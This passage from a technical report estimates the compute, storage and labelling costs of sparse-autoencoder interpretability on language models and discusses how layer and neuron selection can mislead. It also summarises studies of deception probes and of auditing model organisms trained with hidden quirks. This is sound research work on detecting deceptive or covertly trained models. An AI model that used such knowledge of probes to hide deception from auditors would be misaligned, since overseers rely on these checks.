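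The largest dictionary that Anthropic trained for its Claude 3 Sonnet model had 34 million features. If the team wants that many per site, the size of each dictionary and the compute and cost of training all grow by a factor of 256. Training then takes $6.3\times10^{23}$ FLOP, or 88 per cent of the compute used to train the model being interpreted, and costs \$1.8 million. Each dictionary has 275 billion parameters, 34 times as many as that model, and its weights alone fill seven GPUs.

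The computation can therefore be small or enormous, depending on how many features the team wants. At about 38 million features per site, the dictionaries take as much compute as training the model did. Nobody knows how many features there are to find, but larger dictionaries keep revealing new ones. For *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries with about 32,000 and 128,000 features on the example model. At layer 15, the larger dictionary had a feature for Brexit, while the closest match in the smaller one was a general feature for historical movements.

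Rare features also require more text. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens occurs about four times in 4 billion, too few for a dictionary to learn it well. Looking for ten times as many features in ten times as much text multiplies the compute by a hundred.

### Labelling the features and checking the labels

The first step in labelling is to collect text in which each feature is active, which Anthropic does by searching 100 million tokens. One set of jobs scans parts of the text and records the strongest examples and some random ones for each feature. Another set combines the results, and further passes collect the activations on the surrounding words. For the 12.6 million features in the smaller version of our project, the arithmetic takes only about 14 GPU-hours. Most of the engineering work goes into moving the data, because the examples for any one feature are scattered across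 the dataset.

A language model can then write the labels. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 do this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. Checking the labels was laborious because a model had to predict from each label how strongly the neuron would respond to every token. Newer checks use easier questions. In *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a model reads a label and a mixed list of passages and guesses which passages activate the feature. It guesses badly if the label is vague or wrong.

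The price depends on how many tokens the labelling model reads and writes. Ghilardi and colleagues show it 20 passages of 32 tokens for each feature, or 640 tokens. They then run two checks. In one, the model decides whether a passage activates the feature, and in the other, it decides whether the highlighted words are the right ones. Including the instructions, we assume about 1,000 tokens for writing a label and about 2,000 for the two checks. At 20 cents per million tokens, an assumed price for a small commercial model, each feature costs 0.06 cents.

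At this price, relabelling every neuron in GPT-2 XL would cost about \$180. Labelling the example model's 12.6 million features would cost \$7,500, slightly more than training the dictionaries. Ghilardi and colleagues also write that automated interpretation can cost thousands of dollars. Labelling the same features with a stronger model at \$5 per million tokens would cost \$190,000. Paying people \$60 an hour to label them, at two minutes per feature, would cost \$25 million.

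Together, the five items come to:

| Item | 131,000 features per site | 34 million features per site |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the activations | \$180 | \$180 |
| Storing them for a month | \$63,000 | \$63,000 |
| Training 96 dictionaries | \$6,900 | \$1.8 million |
| Labelling the features | \$2,500 | \$640,000 |
| Checking the labels | \$5,000 | \$1.3 million |
| For comparison: training the model | \$2 million | \$2 million |

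With 34 million features per site, labelling and checking them takes more compute than training the dictionaries, and the whole project takes almost twice as much as training the model did.

In practice, researchers label only a small sample. The Llama Scope dictionaries contain about 21 million features, of which He and colleagues had GPT-4o describe and score 768. They also inspected some features by hand and found about 10 per cent uninterpretable. Ghilardi and colleagues tested only 64 features per dictionary, citing the high cost of annotation. Samples like these show how good a dictionary is on average, but an auditor who looks up a particular feature will usually have to label it first. It may be best to label each feature only when someone needs it, which costs a fraction of a cent.

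A label can pass the check and still be misleading. He and colleagues showed the labelling model only the passages that activated each feature most strongly, so their scores are little evidence of what the feature does when it is weakly active. Patching is still needed to find out whether the feature influences the model's output.

The dictionaries need testing as well. The most direct test replaces a layer's activations with the reconstruction $\hat x$ and measures how much worse the language model predicts text. Lieberum and colleagues used about 2 million tokens for this, which takes just under 3 minutes per dictionary on the example model, or 4.5 hours for all 96. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* lists six more thorough tests, four of which take 20 to 40 minutes each per dictionary and two of which take 5 to 15. Running all six on 96 dictionaries would take 140 to 300 GPU-hours,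 or \$290 to \$610. But both Lieberum and colleagues and McDougall and colleagues point out that researchers still don't agree on a reliable measure of a dictionary's quality.

### What large projects have used

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. All three covered only the residual stream at the middle layer. The researchers chose the residual stream partly because it is smaller than the MLP layer, so training takes less compute. They did not publish the model's size or the compute they used.

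Returns diminished as the dictionaries grew. The share of "dead" features, which never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, was 2 per cent in the smallest dictionary, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest. So although the largest dictionary had 32 times as many features as the smallest, it had only about 11 times as many live ones, and its compute per live feature was nearly three times its compute per feature overall. The researchers expected better training methods to reduce this waste.

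Templeton and colleagues thought that even their dictionary of 34 million features probably missed most of the features at that one layer, perhaps by orders of magnitude. They judged it untenable to find all features in all layers, because that would take much more compute than training the model had. They gave no calculation and had no estimate of how many features exist, but their assumption does lead to that conclusion on the example model. Finding ten times as many features as in their largest dictionary, at every site and with ten times as much text, would take 88 times the compute used to train the model.

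Gemma Scope covered whole models with far smaller dictionaries, most of them with between 16,000 and 131,000 features. Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained SAEs at three sites in every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, and at a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. The project used more than 20 per cent of GPT-3's training compute and stored about 20 pebibytes (about 23 petabytes) of activations.

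GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so 20 per cent of its training compute is about $6.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP. At our assumed speed and price, that is 87,500 GPU-hours, or \$175,000. This is 25 times the estimate for the example model, mainly because Lieberum and colleagues trained many more dictionaries. They trained more than 2,000 in all, including several versions for each site and size with different numbers of active features, and the main release has more than 400 of them. A team that doesn't know in advance how many active features to use should budget for several versions too.

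Gemma Scope stored each number at 32 bits instead of 16. At that precision, 8 billion tokens for a single site of the 9-billion-parameter model took up about 100 tebibytes. Llama Scope used 16 bits, which halves the space, and cites Gemma Scope's tests, which found little difference in performance.

The successor project, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times as much as the first project, and more than a trillion trained parameters. It covers every layer of the five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. At \$20 per terabyte per month, storing the data would cost \$2.2 million a month, though a company with its own data centres pays much less.

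Full coverage still takes too much compute for some teams. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on 14 GPUs. They covered three sites in every layer of the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models, but only the residual stream in the first nine layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. They say full SAE suites for large models are still highly resource-intensive. By the estimate above, 14 GPUs could train 96 dictionaries for an 8-billion-parameter model in about ten days, but a real project also needs trial runs, several settings per site, and disk space.

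### Dictionaries that span several layers

When each layer has its own dictionary, the same feature can appear in many of them, because the residual stream carries information from one layer to the next. An ordinary transcoder uses a small number of active features to predict an MLP block's output from its input. It has the same shape as an SAE and takes about as much compute to train. A *cross-layer transcoder* avoids much of the repetition between layers by letting a feature that reads from one layer contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. McDougall and colleagues confirmed that this produces attribution graphs with fewer features and connections, which take people less time to read.

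The size of a cross-layer transcoder grows with the square of the number of layers, because each layer's features need a separate decoder for every later layer. A model with $L$ layers has

$$L + (L-1) + \dots + 1 = \frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

such decoders. The example model would need 528 decoders and 32 encoders, compared with 32 of each for ordinary transcoders. With 131,072 features per layer:

| | 32 ordinary transcoders | One cross-layer transcoder |
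|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 34 billion | 301 billion |
| Training compute, 4 billion tokens | 8.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Share of the model's own training | 0.1% | 1% |
| Cost on GPUs | \$2,300 | \$20,000 |
| Memory for training | 550 GB | 4.8 TB |

Memory is the bigger obstacle. A team can train the ordinary transcoders one after another on a single GPU, but the parts of a cross-layer transcoder depend on one another and must all be in memory at once. For the example model, this takes at least 60 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

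*Sparse kernels*, GPU programs that skip multiplications by zero, can avoid most of the arithmetic. Only a few dozen features per layer may be active on a given token, so the decoders have little to compute. The encoders still have to check every feature, but the number of encoders grows only linearly with the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues report that the effective compute then grows roughly linearly too. On the example model, the arithmetic would fall from 10,000 GPU-hours to about 200 in the ideal case, though GPUs are less efficient at such irregular work.

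Sparse kernels don't reduce the number of parameters, so McDougall and colleagues split the decoders across many processors. They still released cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. They also trained crosscoders, which need less compute and cover just four layers, for all five model sizes.

They also saved time by starting from dictionaries they had already trained for single layers. Joining these together directly would produce many duplicates, so the program goes through the layers in order, and each time it picks a feature, it rules out the most similar features in later layers. Training then starts with many active features per token and gradually reduces the number over 50,000 steps. Most of the decoder directions in the finished crosscoders remained fairly close to their starting values, which suggests that much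 of what the crosscoders learned was already in the single-layer dictionaries.

The difference in training time also appears in small models. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) compares training times on a single A100, an older data-centre GPU:

| Method | GPT-2 Large | Pythia-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 2.1 hours | 4.8 hours | 8.2 hours |
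| Sparse-to-sparse | 3.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 12.3 hours |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 6.2 hours | 18.2 hours | 34.4 hours |
| End-to-end SAE | 8.4 hours | 24.8 hours | 50.0 hours |

The sparse-to-sparse method trains a layer's features to also predict the next layer's features, which captures some of the cross-layer information for about 1.5 times the compute of an SAE. An end-to-end SAE is trained on its effect on the language model's final output. It takes the longest to train because every step backpropagates through the language model. McDougall and colleagues use this kind of training only for a short final phase on a few dictionaries.

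A cross-layer transcoder can still be worth its price. Reading one attribution graph costs about \$180 in wages, according to the earlier estimate. If the transcoder's smaller graphs halved that cost, the extra \$18,000 of dense training on the example model would pay off after about 200 graphs.

### Ways to reduce the bill

Using dictionaries that someone else has trained saves the most. Llama Scope (He, Shu and colleagues) provides 256 dictionaries for the example model, with two sizes at each of four positions in all 32 layers (the fourth position is a transcoder), and anyone can download them. Training them again would cost about \$11,500 if each one used 4 billion tokens.

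Downloaded dictionaries also work reasonably well on text and models they weren't trained on. Llama Scope's dictionaries were trained on passages of up to 1,024 tokens, but their reconstruction error at the end of 8,192-token documents was only 12 per cent higher. They were also trained on the base model, before Meta trained it to follow instructions, and performed about as well on the instruction-following version, except at the last layer. A dictionary can therefore still work after a modest update to the model, while the amortised explainers described earlier may not. For larger changes, the team can continue training the old dictionary. McDougall and colleagues did this for the chat versions of Gemma 3 and found it faster than starting again.

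Sparse kernels also help teams that train their own ordinary SAEs. Of the 12 FLOPs per feature and number, only the 2 for the encoder's forward pass must be computed for every feature. The other 10 are needed almost only for active features, so sparse kernels can cut the arithmetic to about a sixth, from 0.34 to 0.06 per cent of the model's training compute.

Ghilardi and colleagues reduce the number of dictionaries instead. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their method, Group-SAE, divides the layers into $G$ groups and trains one dictionary for each. The total computation falls from $A + LT$ to

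$$A + GT.$$

The program groups layers by measuring the average angle between their activations on 10 million tokens and repeatedly merging the most similar groups. It uses the smallest number of groups that keeps the layers within each group similar enough. The last layer always gets its own dictionary because its activations behave differently.

| Model | Layers | Groups | Compute with one SAE per layer | Compute with groups | Saving |
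|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 6 | 1.34 × 10¹⁸ | 0.77 × 10¹⁸ | 42.5% |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 9 | 4.73 × 10¹⁸ | 2.21 × 10¹⁸ | 53.3% |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 6 | 12.48 × 10¹⁸ | 5.77 × 10¹⁸ | 53.7% |

The share of variation that the dictionaries failed to reconstruct rose by about 1.5 percentage points. Training a smaller dictionary for every layer with the same total compute did worse. On Pythia 1B, inserting the smaller dictionaries' reconstructions raised the language model's prediction loss by 8.1 per cent, compared with 6.4 per cent for the groups' dictionaries. Choosing the groups by similarity mattered less, and on the smallest model, evenly spaced groups disturbed the predictions less than similarity-based ones.

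If 12 dictionaries, one per group of layers, could replace the 32 separate ones for the example model's residual stream, the computation would cost about \$1,000 instead of \$2,500. There would also be proportionally fewer features to label and check, which would save another \$1,600. But Ghilardi and colleagues tested only the Pythia models, all with a dictionary 16 times as wide as the activations, so it is uncertain how well grouping works on a model eight times larger.

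The remaining large item is storage. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, asked whether a dictionary needs fresh activations throughout its training or can reuse a smaller set many times. They ran most of their experiments on layer 15 of the example model. With the total amount of training fixed, reconstruction improved quickly as the stored set grew and then levelled off. The table shows the smallest set that came within half a percentage point of the best result, for training on 1.28 billion tokens:

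| Features | Different activations needed | Times reused | Reduction in storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20 million | 64 | 64 times |
| 32,000 | 40 million | 32 | 32 times |
| 64,000 | 80 million | 16 | 16 times |
| 128,000 | 160 million | 8 | 8 times |

For the smallest dictionary, storage falls from 9.5 tebibytes to 153 gibibytes, which fits on a laptop. Larger dictionaries need more varied activations, so their storage falls by less. If the eightfold reduction holds for the 96 dictionaries in our project, they need 390 terabytes instead of 3.1 petabytes, and a month's storage costs \$7,900. The saving could be larger, because for most dictionary sizes the number of activations needed hardly grew as training got longer. But Koriagin and colleagues did not test training runs longer than 1.28 billion tokens, and for the largest dictionary the number needed doubled between 640 million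 and 1.28 billion tokens.

Reusing activations also saves computation if a team trains only one dictionary. Let $N$ be the number of tokens in training, $U$ the number of different activations, and $C_{\text{gen}}$ and $C_{\text{SAE}}$ the compute per token for generating an activation and for training on it. Compared with generating fresh activations throughout, the compute falls by a factor of

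$$\frac{N\,(C_{\text{gen}} + C_{\text{SAE}})}{U\,C_{\text{gen}} + N\,C_{\text{SAE}}}.$$

For a dictionary with 131,000 features on the example model, $C_{\text{gen}}$ is 16 billion FLOP and $C_{\text{SAE}}$ is 6.4 billion, so reusing each activation eight times cuts the compute by a factor of 2.7. When 96 dictionaries share the same activations, generating them takes such a small part of the total compute that further reuse saves almost nothing.

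A dictionary trained on a reused set of stored tokens can't learn a feature that never occurs in that set. If a feature appears on average once in 100 million tokens, and the occurrences are independent, a set of 160 million has about a 20 per cent chance of not containing it, and a set of 20 million has an 82 per cent chance. The reconstruction score may not show this gap, because such rare features contribute almost nothing to the average. An auditor looking for rare and dangerous behaviour should therefore store more than the table suggests, or add text in which that behaviour is likely to occur.

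### Frontier-size models

The judgement by Templeton and colleagues still seems to be the only published one about a commercial model, and nobody appears to have published a detailed bill for a frontier model in 2026. The formulas above do allow a rough projection. A transformer with $L$ layers of width $d$ has about $12\,Ld^2$ parameters, as Kaplan and colleagues calculated. If a team trains a dictionary at $s$ sites per layer on $D_{\text{SAE}}$ tokens, and the model's developer used $D_{\text{train}}$ tokens, then

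$$\frac{\text{compute for the dictionaries}}{\text{compute for the model}} \approx \frac{12\,dF\,D_{\text{SAE}}\,sL}{6\,(12\,Ld^2)\,D_{\text{train}}} = \frac{s}{6}\cdot\frac{F}{d}\cdot\frac{D_{\text{SAE}}}{D_{\text{train}}}.$$

The number of layers cancels out of the share, and the width matters only through $F/d$, the number of features per activation dimension. The share therefore stays the same for larger models as long as the dictionaries grow in proportion to the width.

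The largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. With 32 features for each number in the activation, as in our smaller project, a dictionary has 524,000 features. Training a dictionary at each of 378 sites would take about 0.4 per cent of the model's training compute, a slightly larger share than for the example model. But the absolute figures are much larger, at about 216,000 GPU-hours, \$430,000, and 50 petabytes of activations.

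Many large models are *mixtures of experts*, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the total number of parameters is a poor guide to the compute involved. Training compute depends on the active parameters, and *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) counts it this way. The compute needed for the dictionaries depends on the width and the number of layers.

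The projection is probably too optimistic for a team that wants complete coverage, because a more capable model may well have learned more concepts per unit of width. If the number of features grows faster than the width, the share of compute also grows. Templeton and colleagues concluded that the field needs much more efficient algorithms. They suggested building the dictionaries as mixtures of experts, so that each token is compared with only some of the features, and using gradients to learn rare features from less text.

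## Choosing which layers and neurons to analyse

A dictionary for the middle of the example model costs about \$160, made up of \$72 for training it and \$90 for running half the network over 4 billion tokens. Dictionaries for all 96 sites cost about \$7,000, before storage and labels. Most teams therefore analyse only part of a model, and their conclusions can depend on which part they pick. Choosing carefully adds little to the cost, because most selection methods take minutes on one GPU.

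### Choosing a layer

The simplest rule is to take the middle layer. Templeton and colleagues did so to save compute and because they expected the middle of the model to contain interesting, abstract features. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained dictionaries on ten language models and used the middle block of each for most experiments. Their description of the set-up doesn't explain the choice. McDougall and colleagues write that much earlier work covers only a single layer, but nobody seems to have counted how many papers choose the middle one or how many justify it.

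The evidence for choosing middle layers is mixed. *CE-Bench* (2025) scored dictionaries at several depths of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, and those at layers 10 and 15 scored highest. But the score depends on the few most responsive features in each dictionary, so it is a poor measure of the rest. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tested automatically written explanations at five depths of Gemma 2 9B and found a distinct dip in their scores at the layer halfway through the model.

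Middle layers are a poor choice for finding signals that form shortly before the output. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) looked for SAE features that predict whether a model will call an external tool. In GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, 13 of the 20 most useful features were in layer 23, the last of the six layers monitored, and only three were in layer 15 or earlier. In a Gemma model, the best features were concentrated in layers 40 and 53.

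Analysing layers at several fixed depths is less risky than relying on a single layer. Gemma Scope 2 has dictionaries of up to about 262,000 features for every layer, but its widest range of sizes, up to a million features, is available only at 25, 50, 65 and 85 per cent of the way through each model. In the 62-layer Gemma 3 27B, these are layers 16, 31, 40 and 53. On the example model they would be layers 8, 16, 21 and 27, and four residual-stream dictionaries of 131,000 features would cost about \$440. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the four depths for finding features linked to a behavioural trait, and transcoders on all layers for tracing circuits. Using only fixed depths relies on the assumption that nothing important appears and disappears between two of them, which is plausible because neighbouring layers have similar activations.

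A sweep tests every layer. The team runs prompts with and without some property through the model, and at each layer fits a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations. Running 2,000 prompts through the example model takes 160 seconds, and the activations at the last token of each prompt take up half a gigabyte. The sweep costs 9 cents, not counting a few minutes on an ordinary processor.

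*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) ran such a sweep on four Gemma 3 models. It measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one. Every layer beyond 30 per cent depth scored above 0.996. The best layers were 8 of 26, 33 of 34, 23 of 48 and 27 of 62, but they led by only a few thousandths, so almost any layer after the first third would work for detecting deception.

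When scores differ more between layers, choosing the best layer on the test data exaggerates the result. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) avoids this by choosing the layer on separate validation data before the test. The chosen layer was 19, but layers 16 to 23 all scored well, so the result didn't depend on one layer. Even a careful sweep shows only that a layer contains the information, which the network may not use.

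Coarse patching tests where the information affects the output by patching one whole attention layer or MLP block at a time, across all tokens together. The example model has 64 such blocks, so a pair of prompts takes 5.1 seconds, and a hundred pairs take 8.5 minutes and cost 28 cents. The team can then study the neurons in the layers where patching had the largest effect. Patching each neuron in three layers, again across all tokens together, takes 57 minutes per pair of prompts, compared with 10 hours for all 32 layers.

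Coarse patching assumes that a block containing important neurons has a measurable effect as a whole, so it fails when the effects of two groups of neurons in the same block cancel out. It is therefore more useful for choosing a layer than for finding single neurons, which attribution patching does in fewer passes.

### Choosing neurons

Selecting neurons by their activation on a concept takes one run of the model over suitable text. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), which matches similar neurons in different models, tested how much text such a selection needs. The selected set became more stable as the text grew from a thousand tokens to 100 million, and the study chose 10 million. Running the example model on that much text takes 13 minutes and costs 44 cents. A full study takes longer. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*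 (2025) used up to 280 hours on older GPUs to select neurons in several models and test them against random ones.

A small share of a model's neurons can strongly affect its output. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) identified 5,228 neurons linked to grammatical categories in a model with as many neurons as the example model (14,336 in each of 32 layers). Disabling these neurons, 1.1 per cent of the total, changed the grammatical category of the next word in 41.2 per cent of cases on average, compared with 3.6 per cent when the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer were disabled.

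But a neuron's association with a concept doesn't show how the neuron affects the model's output. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) selected neurons associated with literary prose. Removing 50 of them from layer 21 raised the style score of the model's text from 0.793 to 0.997, so those neurons seem to have been suppressing literary style.

Ranking neurons by gradient, as attribution patching does, accounts for their effect on the output. Ranking them over a hundred pairs of prompts takes 32 seconds, and it works well for narrowing down which neurons to analyse as long as the output changes roughly in proportion to the activation.

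Shapley values don't need that assumption, and they also give credit to neurons that can replace each other. But at 100 passes per neuron, computing them for a single prompt takes 32 hours and \$64 for one layer, and 42 days for all layers. Using the gradient to pick 200 candidates and estimating Shapley values only for those, while leaving the other neurons unchanged, is cheaper. This takes 27 minutes and costs 89 cents.

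Ranking SAE features by importance can also favour features that don't recur when the SAE is retrained. Delisle and Tan traced this problem to *massive activations*, a few enormous values that can make nearly all the variation in a layer lie along one direction. Many different sets of features can rebuild that direction, and each training run finds a different set. Removing one of these features does great damage, so they come out at the top of the ranking. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a dictionary from another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

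For an existing dictionary, a simple remedy is to exclude the features that point even slightly along the dominant direction. When Delisle and Tan did this, they removed at most 4 per cent of the features, and between 77.5 and 96 per cent of the new top 50 had a match in another run. For the example model, the rate was 56 per cent before the exclusion. Nearly all of that model's massive activations occur at the first token of a text, and leaving out that token reduces the dominant direction's share of the variation from 97 to 3 per cent.

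A random sample requires no ranking and no assumptions about which neurons matter. It usually contains few interesting neurons, but it is the only one of these selections that shows how common a property is in the whole model.

### How a selection can mislead

A feature can be spread across several layers, which researchers call *cross-layer superposition*. Suppose the example model represents "this contract has expired" with a strength of 1, of which layer 10 contributes 0.4, layer 14 contributes 0.35 and layer 20 contributes 0.25. Someone who studies only the MLP block in layer 14 sees about a third of the feature. A residual-stream dictionary at layer 16 captures 0.75, because the stream adds up all earlier outputs. Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream partly to reduce this problem, but they point out that a dictionary at one layer still misses what later layers add.

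How often this happens is hard to measure. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined two public cross-layer transcoders, for models with 1 and 2 billion parameters. Features that didn't match any single neuron generally had more than 80 per cent of their output weight, measured by vector length, in later layers. This suggests that it may happen often, but a transcoder can spread a feature across layers even when the model doesn't.

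Finding the same feature in many layers doesn't prove cross-layer superposition. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), one layer may have formed the feature and the residual stream then carried it forward, in which case a dictionary at any later layer can find it. If several layers formed it together, only a joint analysis shows how. Crosscoders are meant to provide that analysis, but *fmxcoders* (2026) reports that the standard design often fails to learn features that span layers. The paper's version randomly hides layers during training, which penalises features that depend on only one layer.

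Small groups of neurons can be just as spread out. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) found a group of nine neurons behind the choice between "there is" and "there are". They are in nine different layers, from layer 0 to layer 29, so studying any one layer would reveal at most one of them.

Later layers can also weaken or reverse an effect through the cancellation described earlier. Someone who analyses only layer 12 can't tell whether layer 25 undoes most of its effect. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites measurements on 18 models in which the components pushing against the predicted token had a median of seven times the total weight of those supporting it.

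Many neurons are *polysemantic*, which means they respond to several unrelated things. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes how this makes it harder to locate a function in particular neurons. A neuron can look specific to a concept because the concept is so common in the test text. Suppose a neuron is active on 90 per cent of tokens about mortgages and 2 per cent of all others. In a test set with equal numbers of both, 98 per cent of its activity is on mortgage tokens. In ordinary text, where perhaps one token in a thousand is about mortgages, the figure is 4 per cent.

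Backup components make other components look unimportant. GPT-2 Small has three attention heads that copy a name into the answer, and eight known backups that take over when those three are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads by the effect of removing each one alone. The ranking separated the backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.60, close to chance. With the three main heads already removed, the AUROC rose to 0.94. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) studied 50 groups of two or more heads whose joint removal produced a target impairment. Removing a single head from a group never produced that impairment.

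Researchers usually describe this as self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues instead that the opposing heads are already active in the unaltered model. In either case, removing one component at a time gives a misleading ranking. Testing every pair among the example model's 1,024 heads would take 11.6 hours, but removing the top three heads and retesting the others one at a time takes 82 seconds.

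The remaining source of error is chance. Suppose a team compares each neuron's activation on two sets of prompts to find neurons related to a concept, but none of the example model's 459,000 neurons has anything to do with it. About 23,000 neurons will show a statistically significant difference at the usual 5 per cent level. The largest difference will be nearly five standard errors from zero, so a chart of the top ten neurons will look convincing. Choosing neurons on half of the prompts and testing them on the other half reveals most of these false positives.

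### Conclusions that changed with the choice

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how far two competent analysts could disagree about the same model. Mahale searched GPT-2 Small for the circuit that identifies which of two people receives something, using 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published software. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The behaviour was placed mainly in early layers by 47.9 per cent of the circuits and mainly in late layers by 43.6 per cent. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their connections.

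Part of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. Among pairs of circuits of the same size, 27 per cent still differed in location, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits. The searches therefore found real structure, but an auditor could not rely on a single search to locate it. Mahale tested one small model on one task, so the rate of disagreement may differ in larger models.

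Delisle and Tan's result also depends on the layer. In Pythia 1.4B, the share of the 50 most important features that had a match in another training run was 14 per cent at block 3, 8 per cent at block 12 and 96 per cent at the final block. A team that studied only one part of the model would therefore judge important features unreliable or reliable depending on whether it chose the middle or the end.

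The choice of prompts can affect a probe's performance more than the choice of layer. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes for deception and found that the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives, explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance. The choice of layer explained far less. A team that has already tested every layer may gain more from trying other prompts than from refining its choice of layer.

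Two sensible rules can also pick different neurons. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) used two rules to look for neurons that help recognise machine-written text. One fitted a regression that favours small sets, and the other ranked each neuron separately. For text from four of the language models tested, the regression chose 58 to 74 neurons and the ranking chose 238 to 784, with little overlap. The smaller sets worked at least as well, but neither rule shows that the neurons it leaves out are irrelevant.

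Even the way a model acquired a behaviour affects what an analysis finds. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to have hidden quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods, adjusted so the quirk was about equally strong each time. Four interpretability techniques still differed greatly in how well they revealed it. For each technique, Szablewski and colleagues report the best result from two or three layers. An auditor who doesn't know the quirk can't choose the best layer this way, and should expect worse results.

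### Four checks

Repeating a probe analysis at neighbouring layers takes almost no extra work, because the sweep has already covered those layers. To repeat a dictionary analysis, the team can use published dictionaries where they exist, as they do for the example model. If a finding at layer 16 disappears at layers 15 and 17, it may be an artefact of that dictionary. But some features change quickly near the first and last layers, so if a finding disappears there, that is weaker evidence of an error.

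A comparison with random selections shows whether the chosen neurons are special. The random sets should be the same size, come from the same layers and have similar activation levels, because removing a very active neuron does more damage whatever it represents. With $K$ random sets, the smallest possible p-value, the probability of such a result by chance, is

$$p_{\min} = \frac{1}{K+1}.$$

*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) averages over 10 random sets. This is a useful baseline, but 10 sets cannot give a p-value of this kind below 0.09. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) uses 320 sets for each of 16 concepts. Testing 16 concepts at once requires a stricter threshold of $0.05/16 = 0.0031$, and 320 sets are just enough to reach it. Only eight of the 16 selections did more damage than every random set at the end of training, and only two did after 4.2 billion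 training tokens. A few random sets happened to contain neurons that the model depends on heavily, which a comparison with the average random set would have hidden.

Removing the selection shows whether the behaviour needs it, while removing everything else tests if the selection is enough to produce the behaviour. The results can differ when other neurons act as backups, because removing the selected neurons then changes little even if they are enough on their own. If neurons in several layers contain the same information, the team should remove them all at once, as *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) does.

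Finally, a report on the analysis should state what share of the model the team examined. One residual-stream dictionary covers 1 of the example model's 96 sites, and 200 neurons are 0.04 per cent of its neurons. The report should also state the selection rule and how many alternatives the team tried. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) found that outsiders often can't distinguish cherry-picked explanations from ordinary variation, even when they know the stated procedure. The study concerns counterfactuals, but its proposed remedy of fixing the rules beforehand also works for choosing neurons.

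### A worked example

Suppose the bank wants to know whether the example model takes an applicant's nationality into account. The team writes pairs of 1,000-token applications that differ only in nationality and follows this plan:

| Step | Forward passes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fit probes for nationality at all 32 layers | 2,000 | 2.7 minutes |
| Patch 64 blocks on 100 pairs | 6,400 | 8.5 minutes |
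| Rank all neurons by gradient on the same pairs | 200, plus 100 backward | 32 seconds |
| Run 500 new pairs, then patch the top 200 neurons, then all others | 2,000 | 2.7 minutes |
| Patch 99 random sets of 200 neurons on the new pairs | 49,500 | 66 minutes |

The total is 80 minutes, or \$2.70, and most of it pays for the random comparison.

Suppose changing the nationality reverses the decision in 80 of the 500 new pairs. Patching only the 200 selected neurons reverses it in 48, and no random set reverses it in more than three. The p-value is 1 per cent, so the selected neurons very probably carry information about nationality that affects decisions. But patching all the other neurons instead reverses 36 decisions. The bank can't solve the problem by disabling the 200 neurons, because the information also passes through other neurons.

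The bank's regulator then asks how common such neurons are. The 200 cannot answer this, because the team selected them for their effect. It has to draw neurons at random and check each one against a definition fixed in advance. The calculation is the one used earlier to test a sufficient reason with random replacements. To rule out a share of $p$ with 95 per cent confidence, the team needs a sample without a single find of size

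$$n \approx \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

The table adjusts this for the limited number of neurons and assumes that a person takes two minutes per neuron at \$60 an hour.

| Share to rule out | Neurons in the example model | Sample needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 4,588 | 300 | \$600 |
| 0.1 per cent | 459 | 3,000 | \$6,000 |
| 0.01 per cent | 46 | 29,000 | \$58,000 |
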